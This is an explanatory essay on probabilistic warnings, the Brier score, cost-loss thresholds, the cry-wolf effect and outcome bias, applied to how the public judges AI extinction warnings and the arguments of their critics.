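# Outcome bias and how the public judges AI risk warnings after the fact

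## What a probabilistic warning claims

If someone correctly warns that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, nine times out of ten it won't happen. Meteorologists and psychologists have studied for decades how audiences treat people after such warnings, and the subject now matters to researchers who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm. In *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, the AI researcher Katja Grace reports that several people have asked her whether AI safety advocates "cried wolf" over some earlier GPT model (the family of models behind ChatGPT). She suspects that people who see real risks keep quiet for fear of being accused of this. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reluctance across ten studies with 5,342 participants. People held back from warning about unlikely large-scale risks because they expected to be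 blamed if nothing happened.

Whether that blame is fair depends on what the warner claimed, and a probability is a peculiar kind of claim.

### Probability and calibration

A hydrologist tells a river town on Thursday that there is a 10% chance of a flood in the main street by Sunday night. If the street stays dry, the result is a non-event, meaning that the event warned of did not happen by the date given. Neither a non-event nor a flood would show that the hydrologist was wrong, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

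A hydrologist who gives a 10% chance of flooding is claiming that a flood should follow about one in ten of all such forecasts. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, though meteorologists often call it reliability. The same test applies at every probability. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a reference work for people who run weather warning systems, gives the example of an event forecast at 40%, which must occur on 40% of the occasions. The forecasts can be about different kinds of events. Anyone can pool forecasts that give a 10% chance to a flood, an election upset and a failed rocket launch, then count how many of the events happened. This is useful for events that have no series of identical past cases.

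Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated hydrologist who gives ten independent 10% warnings still has about a 35% chance of seeing no flood (0.9 to the tenth power). Real forecasters are often badly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. It rained even less often when they gave lower figures, so the forecasts were informative, but the probabilities were too high.

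A forecaster can also be calibrated without being useful. If the river floods on one weekend in a hundred, a hydrologist who says 1% every week is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which weekends are riskier.

### The Brier score

Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a grade that would reward both calibration and the ability to tell a dangerous weekend from an ordinary one. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The 10% flood warning scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the street stays dry and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it floods. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, flood and no flood, and so gives 0.02 and 1.62.)

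Suppose there is a flood on exactly one of ten such weekends, as a 10% chance implies. Four forecasters who each give one fixed probability for all ten weekends would then fare as follows.

| Stated probability | Score on a dry weekend | Score on a flooded weekend | Average over the ten weekends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

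The forecaster who said 10% has the best average, and this holds generally. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Over a long run, then, forecasters score best by stating their honest probabilities. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". He designed the score to reward honesty because earlier grading schemes had tempted forecasters to hedge or play the system.

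Over a short run, the warner can score worse than a sceptic. A sceptic who says 0% every week scores better than the hydrologist by 0.01 points on nine weekends out of ten, and worse by 0.19 on the tenth. Anyone who checks a single weekend will probably find the sceptic ahead.

The Brier score also doesn't account for what a flood would cost. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much it helps someone make a decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and hardly any value. A 10% flood forecast can score badly on a weekend when the town floods and still have high value, because the warning saved the town a lot of money.

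### Forecasts, warnings and advice

The hydrologist's 10% is a forecast, a statement of how likely something is. A warning is a forecast of harm issued to prompt action, so the 10% becomes a warning when the town sends it to every phone on the main street. "Move your stock upstairs" is advice, a statement about what to do. The forecast can be right and the advice wrong, for instance if moving the stock would cost more than the flood.

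Listeners tend to confuse forecasts with recommendations. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, the psychologists Collins and Mandel (2019) argue that people hear a recommendation even in a forecast given alone, and hear it more clearly when the forecast uses words such as "unlikely" instead of a percentage. They recommend that experts use numbers for the forecast and give their advice separately, with reasons. The expert risks losing credibility, which is how much an audience trusts a speaker and thinks the speaker competent.

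### The cost-loss threshold

How likely must a flood be before a warning is worth acting on? Suppose a shopkeeper can move the stock upstairs at a cost C, and that a flood would otherwise destroy stock worth L. Let p be the probability of the flood. If the shopkeeper does nothing, the average cost over many such weekends is p × L. If the shopkeeper moves the stock, the cost is C whether or not the river rises. Moving therefore pays when C is less than p × L, which is the same as saying

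p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the cost-loss threshold, the probability above which precaution pays. If moving the stock costs $1,000 and a flood would ruin $100,000 worth, the threshold is 1%. The hydrologist's forecast of 10% is ten times that, and doing nothing would cost $10,000 on average.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same calculation to Aesop's fable. They put the cost of the villagers' run up the hill at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and the loss from a wolf attack at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). That gives a threshold of 0.1, so the boy should have shouted whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%. Aesop's boy was lying, but even an honest boy following this rule could have raised false alarms in up to 90% of his warnings. The villagers stopped listening when around 67% had been false.

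Suppose the threshold is 1% and the hydrologist warns the shopkeeper on a hundred weekends, each with a flood probability of just over 1%. Moving the stock a hundred times costs $100,000 and saves, on average, slightly more than that. The warnings are worth having even though about ninety-nine of them are followed by no flood. Grace likewise argues that if the carnage is a hundred times worse than the precaution, preventing it is worth up to ninety-nine false alarms.

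The rule assumes a single C and a single L, but these differ from person to person. A reader of Grace's essay objected that a shepherd may stand to lose a hundred times the cost of a warning while his neighbours, who do the running, stand to lose only ten times theirs, so the twentieth false alarm is still worth it to him but not to them. Roulston and Smith similarly argue that a forecaster who announces only that there will or will not be a flood has chosen a threshold for everybody, whereas one who gives the probability lets each listener apply their own.

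The rule also minimizes average loss, but a shopkeeper whom one flood would bankrupt has reason to be more cautious. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with C a tenth of L. For a forecasting system of given skill, the lowest average loss comes from raising the alarm on 8% of the uneventful days, but the best protection against a very bad month comes from raising it on 23% of them. Stephenson also found that forecasting systems generally lose their skill as events become more extreme. For the very rarest events, a system that gives only yes-or-no warnings will beat doing nothing, on average, only if it warns much less often than the event occurs. So a huge L does not justify an alarm unless the forecaster has some real ability to tell when p is above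 the threshold.

### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

In technical use, a false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event, whether or not the warning was sound when given. If the street is dry on Monday morning, the hydrologist's 10% warning counts as a false alarm, but it was still a good warning. In everyday use, the phrase also suggests that someone was at fault.

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms. In the WMO group's invented example, forecasters predict rain on 120 days of a year and 38 of those days stay dry, so the ratio is 38/120, or 0.32. The false alarm rate is the same 38 days divided by all 260 dry days in the year, or 0.15. Writers often confuse the two, and Roulston and Smith say "rate" for the ratio. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes and colleagues, 2007) reports a ratio of 0.76 for American tornado warnings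 in 2003.

A well-calibrated warner with a 1% threshold will average at most 99 false alarms per disaster, and will reach that number only if every warning is issued at exactly 1%. Warnings issued at 10% average nine false alarms per disaster. Most warners will issue a mixture, and Roulston and Smith calculate the share of warnings that are false alarms when forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. That share is half of one minus the threshold, or about half for a 1% threshold. Forecast probabilities for disasters cluster near zero, which pushes the share towards its 99% maximum.

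The simple calculation assumes that a false alarm costs only the precautions taken. It leaves out the cry-wolf effect, a fall in trust or response caused by earlier false alarms, which would add a further cost. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, which includes this effect, the share of people who heed a warning equals the lowest probability at which the forecaster issues one. A forecaster who warns at 10% and above therefore gets a response from one person in ten. If precautions cost very little and forecast probabilities are evenly spread, the effect raises the best threshold from near zero to 1/√3, or about 58%. At the time, the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

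That result rests on a guess about how people behave, and Roulston and Smith admit that the true relationship was poorly understood. Raising the threshold also helps little with the rarest dangers. When the audience ignores everything short of near-certainty and forecasts that confident hardly ever occur, raising it saves less than 5% of the average cost in their model.

### Conditional warnings and the preparedness paradox

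The hydrologist might instead say that the old levee has a 10% chance of giving way this weekend unless the town shores it up. This is a conditional warning, which describes the risk if the town does nothing. If volunteers pile up sandbags and the levee holds, that does not refute the warning, because the town did act.

Residents may not see it that way, because successful prevention makes the danger look as if it had never been serious, an effect called the preparedness paradox. On Monday, the dry street and the pile of sandbags look like proof of a wasted weekend. If the forecast was about the water level, anyone can check it against the river gauge, since sandbags do not change how high the river rises. But if a levee holds after repairs, no gauge shows whether it would have failed without them. Someone would have to find a similar levee that nobody repaired.

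A conditional warning also lets a careless warner avoid blame, since almost any response, however weak, can be cited as the reason nothing happened. Grace worries that warnings of every kind could give alarmists deniability for an unlimited number of alarms, so she proposes collecting detailed track records of people's predictions and scoring them properly.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Two errors of judgement can make a dry Monday count against the hydrologist more than it should. Hindsight bias is believing, once an event is known, that it was more predictable than it was. A resident with hindsight bias sees the dry street and decides that the river was obviously never going to rise, and that any competent person would have said 1%. Outcome bias is rating a decision or forecast by how things turned out, when the outcome gives no new information about its quality. A resident with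 outcome bias may agree that 10% was the right figure on Thursday and ample reason to warn, but still think worse of the warning because the street stayed dry.

Outcome bias and hindsight bias can also have opposite effects on how people judge a warning. After a flood, outcome bias makes the warning look wise, while hindsight bias makes the flood look inevitable and the hydrologist look timid for having said only 10%.

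*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) distinguishes two ways an outcome can affect how people judge a decision. It can change their estimate of how probable the event was, which then changes their verdict, or it can change the verdict directly. Baruch Fischhoff had demonstrated the shift in probability estimates in 1975. To isolate the direct effect, Baron and Hershey told participants the odds in advance. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision to operate, sometimes after reading that he lived and sometimes after reading that he died. They rated it lower when he died, although his death gave them no reason to revise the 8%.

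Baron and Hershey note that taking outcomes into account is not always a mistake. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a hint of a bad decision. Outcomes can also teach something about the odds in similar cases. For example, someone who draws cards, with replacement, from a deck known to be ordinary learns nothing about its share of red cards, but someone who has no idea what is in the deck learns a little from every draw. Similarly, a resident who has followed the hydrologist's forecasts for thirty years already knows roughly how reliable they are. A newcomer does not, and can reasonably learn something from one dry weekend, though not much after a 10% warning.

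## Three views of warnings that do not come true

Writers on risk disagree about whether a town is wrong to think less of a hydrologist whose flood warning did not come true. Some say it is, because the public then punishes people for sound warnings and frightens others into silence. Others say it is not, because anyone who has heard many false alarms is right to discount the next warning. Still others doubt that false alarms reduce trust in warners by much, or that people who trust a warner less will stop heeding the warnings.

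These views can overlap because the disagreement is partly about fairness and partly about fact. Someone could think that the public judges warners unfairly and also that this does little damage.

### The public punishes sound warnings

Grace notes that a very bad event is worth warning about even when it is unlikely, so we should expect most of what good warners warn about not to happen. This makes it hard for a society to credit good warners, because what bad warners warn about usually doesn't happen either.

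Grace thinks people handle this difficulty badly. People now use "crying wolf" for anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. She thinks this usage carries little suggestion of deceit, so an honest person can be accused of it after a single warning. When people asked her about the earlier GPT model, she was tempted to assure them that she didn't remember any alarm about it, and she thinks she probably gave that answer. She now thinks the answer is harmful because it implies that even one such warning would have been shameful.

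If everyone assumes that a person or movement gets only one chance to raise an alarm, the first warning has to be about "the most undeniably big, bad, real wolf". Anyone who sees a smaller or less certain danger will wait. Suppose a danger justifies precautions when its probability is above 1%, but experts fear blame so much that they speak only above 50%. They will then say nothing about dangers between 1% and 50%, all of which justify precautions. Nobody will blame the experts for their silence, since the public rarely finds out about a warning that nobody gave. Participants in the experiments by Caviola and colleagues withheld warnings in this way.

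In 2023, after prominent scientists and executives had signed public statements about extinction, some people who work on AI risk began to worry that the statements had attracted support too early. If dangerous AI was still decades away, they feared, the public would hear about extinction for years without seeing one, and would remember the warnings of 2023 the way many people remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of resource exhaustion, as a failed prophecy. Political leaders who had supported the cause would be embarrassed. This could happen just as the real danger was approaching, when support would matter most. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years should be 90% confident of facing this problem when the ten years are over.

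Grace objects to judging a warner on one miss, but she concedes that many misses can show that someone's probabilities are too high. She worries that low probabilities could excuse any number of false alarms.

One reader of Grace's essay argued that if the public does overreact to false alarms, saving one's credibility for the greatest danger is a valid reason to keep quiet about lesser ones, but agreed that the public's habit is what ought to change. Another thought honest warners had no problem, because audiences would notice how often they were right and adjust. A good audience would do that, but someone has to keep count, and Grace argues that hardly anyone does.

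Her argument assumes that audiences think less of warners whose probabilities were sound, and that warners stay quiet as a result. But fear alone could keep warners quiet, even if audiences are kinder than they expect. In that case, telling experts how people really react might be enough, without changing how the public judges warnings.

### Discounting repeat warners is reasonable

The political scientist John Mueller has argued for decades that people exaggerate threats to national security. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) places warnings about AI at the end of a long line of prophecies. After the First World War, when people dreaded chemical weapons, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Armies hardly used chemical weapons in the next war. H. G. Wells then wrote that the end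 of everything we call life was "close at hand and cannot be evaded". The diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected a war even worse than the one that ended in 1945. In 1979 the eminent international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it.

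Instead, the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller adds that alarmists then turned to the rise of Japan, to China and to terrorism, and that as these fears subsided they "were left with AI". The people he cites were among the best-informed of their time, and several were certain. Mueller sees little reason to defer to eminence and conviction now, since they were such poor guides to the end of the world in 1945 and 1979.

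But he calls current warners "more cagey" than Morgenthau because they tend to say that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. If we are still here in ten years, he expects that few people will notice and that the alarmists will be free to announce that they were "90 percent right".

The joke expresses the same worry as Grace's concession, since one quiet decade would hardly show whether 10% or 0% was the better estimate. But the lower probability also weakens Mueller's comparison. Wells, Grew and Morgenthau claimed near-certainty, so events proved them wrong. Their failure is good evidence that intellectuals can be absurdly confident about doom, but weaker evidence about people who put the chance at one in ten.

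Mueller asks readers to judge a warning by the record of similar warnings, whoever gave them. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. The think tank CSIS uses a different one. Its *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* presents alarm about AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including a 1964 announcement in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine. Writers in the early 1970s thought the planet could not sustain four billion people, and it now has eight billion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It treats the large number of expected technological apocalypses as a sign of a common social pattern, but accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own assessment.

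Mueller and CSIS list warnings that failed. A fair reference class would also include warnings that came true and dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. It could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The lists do show that confident predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, but they don't show what share were wrong. People would need to know that share to judge how far to discount the next warning.

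Bad forecasts count more directly against the people who made them. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in the AI industry have been wrong, and that working there makes them less reliable commentators. Jones (2026) gives examples from the wider technology business in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the anti-AI campaign Pull The Plug. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that people would walk on Mars within ten years. Mark Zuckerberg promised that we would soon work and shop in the Metaverse, his company's virtual world.

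Although these were promises, not warnings, people who habitually overestimate how fast technology will advance may also overestimate how soon it could kill everyone. But the same habit could lead them to overestimate their ability to control it, which would make the danger greater than they say.

#### Warnings that help the warner

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. A smoke alarm that rings all day, for example, is not evidence of fire. Several writers think AI companies' warnings are similar, because the companies benefit from talk of extinction whether or not the risk is real.

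Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, opens with a new AI model behaving dangerously, prominent researchers warning of profound risks to humanity, and a call for an immediate halt. He then reveals that this was March 2023, when Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Hundreds of billions of dollars have been invested since, and Serazio hears the same pleas from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt".

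Serazio, who studies media and advertising at Boston College, replies that a warning can work as advertising even if it is sincere and the risk is real. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were both then looking towards a trillion-dollar sale of shares to the public. Investors and customers would justify such sums only if the technology were extraordinarily powerful, and a machine that could end civilization sounds powerful. Such a machine, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not the people giving them intend it.

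*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that the warnings also benefit AI companies politically. American tobacco executives met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, instead draw attention to enormous future harms, which makes discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can be trusted to control it. In his account, European politicians were debating documented harms until 2023. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of an extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.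 Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

One experiment provides some evidence against the simplest form of this argument. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risks from AI became more concerned about catastrophe without becoming less concerned about current harms. But Kayser-Bril's complaint is mainly about politicians, who have limited time and can pass only so many laws, while a survey participant can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. The experiment therefore does not settle whether talk of extinction kept lawmakers from addressing other harms.

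The blogger Scott Alexander gives the most detailed reply to the charge of self-interest in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that if company profits explained the warnings, people with no stake in those profits should be less worried, and they are not. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Some of the best-known warners were also willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk of superintelligence destroying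 humanity. He did not work in technology at the time.

This is strong evidence that most of the people giving the warnings mean what they say. It doesn't rebut Serazio's argument, which never claimed that they were lying, and it can't show that their probabilities are right, since a sincere forecaster can be as wrong as Toynbee was. It mainly removes one reason for ignoring the warnings, because people with nothing to sell are giving them too.

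#### Warnings that make things worse

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of what people warning about AI say. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that AI is already doing harm, that many of its risks are real and that machines will presumably be superintelligent one day. He defends Coxon against personal attacks and considers Coxon a good witness to what people inside the companies believe. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, had publicly confirmed that colleagues feared human extinction, and Hubinger put the chance of it above 10% within a decade.

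But while Marcus trusts these people on how AI systems work and what their colleagues think, he sees less reason to believe that they understand war, politics or how the rest of the world works. A prediction that machines will exterminate humanity depends on all of these. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human being. Marcus says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction explain this with any sophistication. The best attempt he knows is in a bestselling book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he found it weak.

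This is a better reason for doubt than a list of old prophecies, because it concerns the warning itself. A listener who accepts it can put a low probability on extinction by 2030 without holding anyone's past predictions against them.

Marcus also argues that a decade of extinction talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists put in more money every time someone announces that AI will kill us all. He considers the resulting concentration of power a danger in itself, and says the safety research that the warners funded has not solved the central problem. The timing fits his account, but investment also grew because the products improved and customers paid for them, so it is hard to know how much of the money the warnings brought in. Even if he is right, this is an argument against giving the warnings, and it gives no reason to think that they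 are false or that the 10% figure is wrong.

### The damage from false alarms is overstated

Many researchers who study natural hazards are not sure that a run of false alarms changes how people react, something both Grace's supporters and her critics tend to assume. Forecasters have long feared that the high false alarm ratio of American tornado warnings will make the public complacent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and concluded in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that this fear "may be overblown". They also cite Trainor and colleagues' judgement that most hazards research finds no cry-wolf effect on how households think and behave, though several studies of tornado warnings have found one.

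One explanation for why people are so forgiving comes from the early work of the risk communication expert Peter Sandman. *Crying Wolf: The Myths on Warning Fatigue* (Mackie, 2012) describes this work in a research review for Australian bushfire agencies. Sandman held that people understand intuitively that a false alarm is a much smaller problem than a disaster nobody warned them about. In his view, they know that forecasters err on the side of caution, just as they know that a smoke detector will sometimes go off because of toast. If he is right, people already reason roughly in line with the cost-loss threshold, without calculating it.

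People also look for their own evidence. Mackie reports that after a disaster warning they typically look at the sky, check the wind and call the neighbours. Someone who saw black clouds on the day of a false alarm can see why the forecaster was worried.

Mackie tells a version of the fable in which the boy is honest. He sees a real wolf each time, but the villagers make so much noise running up the hill that they scare it away before they see it. After several such rescues they decide that there is no wolf, and they lose the sheep as a result. The story is an example of the preparedness paradox. Mackie calls it the original tale, though in the version usually credited to Aesop the boy is a liar.

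Mackie only partly agrees with those who call the cry-wolf effect a myth. She found that the same researchers who dismiss it often go on to describe a public that has grown apathetic after too many warnings. John Sorensen called it a myth but said that warnings are "not always" weakened by it, which implies that they sometimes are. Sandman also changed his emphasis. Three years after calling the effect weak, he argued that false alarms about pandemic flu would make people very sceptical of the next declared pandemic. In Mackie's account, emergency managers were arguing about warning fatigue without an agreed way to define or measure it.

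Political movements provide a second kind of evidence. Anti-nuclear campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the 1960s, and much of the public still takes the danger seriously although the war has not happened. Environmentalists have made even more predictions that did not come true. Many forecasts from around the first Earth Day, in 1970, predicted disaster by 2000. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn’t the First Earth Day’s Predictions Come True?*, most of the extreme conditions they described had not arrived decades later, yet environmental concern had lasted. Some of the predictions rested on faulty logic, while others failed because they changed what people did.

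The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the usual example of a forecaster who kept his public standing after his predictions failed. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years, and he lost. In 2023 he was still warning on the television programme *60 Minutes* that the next few decades would end civilization as we know it. When Ehrlich died, Lasee (2026) complained in *Paul Ehrlich’s Failed Doomsday Predictions Expose the Media’s Climate Alarmism Double Standard* that news outlets ran respectful tributes and hardly any asked why people should have trusted him.

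Lasee means this as a scandal, but it is also evidence that a warner can be badly wrong without losing his platform. Writing in a conservative outlet nearly sixty years after the book appeared, Lasee used Ehrlich's failed predictions to cast doubt on today's climate warnings. Ehrlich kept his credibility with one audience while another was still using his mistakes against people who had not made them. Average levels of public concern can hide this kind of split.

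Like Mueller's prophecies, the movements are a selected group, because people have mostly forgotten the causes that lost their supporters after failed predictions. Someone would have to follow a whole set of movements from the beginning to find out how often they survive their false alarms.

Some people apply the same optimism to AI. Novelists, film-makers and futurists have warned about intelligent machines since the 1950s, and the public has not dismissed the idea, perhaps because the machines keep getting better. If no catastrophe has come by 2033, AI will be doing far more than it did in 2023, so the warnings may look early instead of silly. But people who have used AI every day for ten years, and mostly benefited from it, may decide that it was always harmless.

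Evidence from storms may not carry over to AI warnings either. People in Alabama know that tornadoes exist, so they learn from a false alarm only that one didn't come this time. No one has seen an AI wipe out a species, so each year without a disaster could make people doubt that the danger exists at all. They also can't check for it by looking outside, as they can with a storm.

### Where the views part

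Grace's argument depends on people marking down a forecaster because of how things turned out, but some of her opponents expect the opposite. Mueller thinks the AI warners will escape blame for being wrong because few people will remember what they said. Historical examples cannot easily settle the question, since famous prophets differ from one another in many ways. Experiments like Baron and Hershey's, in which only the outcome differs, are a better test.

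Grace accepts that trust should fall somewhat, at least after a long enough run of misses, but she and Mueller disagree about how far it should fall and whose misses count. Hubinger was not alive when Toynbee made his forecast, so a listener has to decide how much one generation's failed warning should count against another's.

People may also act on a warning from someone they don't fully trust. A resident who thinks the hydrologist is a bit of an alarmist may still carry the stock upstairs, because it takes ten minutes. Tornado researchers mostly care about whether people take shelter, while Jones is worried about what people believe. Jones fears that inflated claims about extinction, repeated by journalists who don't ask for evidence, leave citizens unsure what to think and may lead them to suspect that the talk is a cover for everyday harms. If Jones is right, bad warnings about AI will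 make people trust good ones less, but if the tornado results hold more widely, people may go on taking precautions anyway.

Any count of false alarms also depends on which disasters people prevented. Mueller treats the peaceful end of the Cold War as a sign that the international system was stable all along. But he also approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial, which says that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If restraint helped to prevent nuclear war, some of the people on his list may have been giving conditional warnings that worked. *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 bestseller that he counts among the failed prophecies, told readers to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons. The world did neither, which counts against the claim that those were the only two options but does not show how close the world came to extinction.

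The wording of a warning might make it easier to judge afterward. Grace hopes that numerical forecasts and scored track records will let the public tell a careful warner from a careless one. Mueller suspects that numbers mostly help the warner, who can never be proved wrong after giving a 10% chance. Both could be wrong if audiences hear "10%" as "this will happen" and blame the speaker when it doesn't.

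Finally, people arguing about AI often assume that the warnings have already failed. Jones says that none of the alarms has come to pass, and Serazio presents the 2023 letter as an earlier round of the same panic. The letter described risks and asked for a six-month pause, but it set no date for a catastrophe. Coxon's warning runs to the end of the decade and Hubinger's to the middle of the 2030s. Whether anyone has cried wolf about AI depends on which warnings set a date that has already passed, and on what was predicted to happen by then.

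## Do people grade forecasters by the outcome?

When someone gives a sound warning and the harm doesn't happen, Grace expects people to think less of that person, while Mueller expects them to forget the warning. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested the more general question of whether people judge a choice or forecast by its result even when they know everything the person who made it knew at the time. Participants have rated choices and forecasts about operations, bets, wars and elections.

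### Decisions that turn out badly

Baron and Hershey ran their first experiment with 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each student read 15 short medical cases, including the heart operation, and rated the decision in each from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. In the heart case, the physician chose to operate, knowing that 8% of patients die. The average rating of that decision was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died.

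Seven pairs of cases differed only in whether the treatment worked, and the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average. In nearly half of the comparisons, though, the student gave both versions the same rating, and many students explained that they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. The experiment therefore probably understated the effect on people who hear only one outcome, as people outside a laboratory do.

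Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should take outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had rated the successes higher. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but they had also rated the successes higher. Eight students are too few to settle much, but their answers suggest that people show outcome bias even when they believe they shouldn't.

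A much larger replication found the bias again, but this time most participants thought that outcomes should count. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their predictions in advance and then gave the heart case to 692 adults online, each of whom read only that the operation had succeeded or only that it had failed. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether one should take the outcome into account, they averaged 4.44 after reading about a success and 4.20 after reading about a failure. Only 44 participants leaned towards ignoring the outcome, and even they rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

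Reminding people of their own standards might help a warner be judged fairly if they think outcomes shouldn't count, but it will do little if most people believe that a good result is part of what makes a decision good. Someone would then have to persuade them that they are wrong. But participants answered the question just after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their rating.

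In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the heart case to 2,058 Americans as part of a long survey. The average rating was 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died. But the operation's stated death rate was 8% in the version where the patient lived and only 2% in the version where he died, so the decision that ended in death was the safer one and deserved the higher rating. The gap therefore probably understates the bias, and it is hard to compare with the gaps in the other two experiments. About a month later the same people rated the same versions again, and the gap was somewhat smaller.

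| Physician decides to operate | Death risk stated (success / failure group) | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, 20 students | 8% / 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, 345 of the 692 adults | 8% / 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Toubia and colleagues, 2,058 adults | 8% / 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| The same adults about a month later | 8% / 2% | 1.64 | 1.04 |

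None of these experiments included a group that never learned how the operation went, so they can't show whether the failure lowered the ratings or the success raised them. The difference matters a lot to people who issue warnings, because the public might punish them when the disaster they predicted doesn't happen, or might only give them extra credit when it does.

#### Trust in the person

People who issue warnings care less about how one decision is rated than about whether others will listen next time. Baron and Hershey's later experiments come closer to measuring this. In one, students read about an operation that a physician had recommended and other staff had carried out, then predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysis left out students who thought outcomes should affect the prediction. The rest rated physicians slightly higher when the operation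 had gone well, by 3.4 points on average. Some of the excluded students saw luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing gambles for both of them. Each choice was between an ordinary deck, half red and half black, and a deck with unknown proportions of the two colors. A red card won $20 for each of them. The students stated how much they would pay, or would have to receive, to let the classmate choose again. They did this before they knew anything about the classmate and again after reading about two of the classmate's gambles, either both won or both lost.

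| Classmate's results | More willing to let them choose | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won both gambles | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| Lost both gambles | 5 | 20 | 30 |

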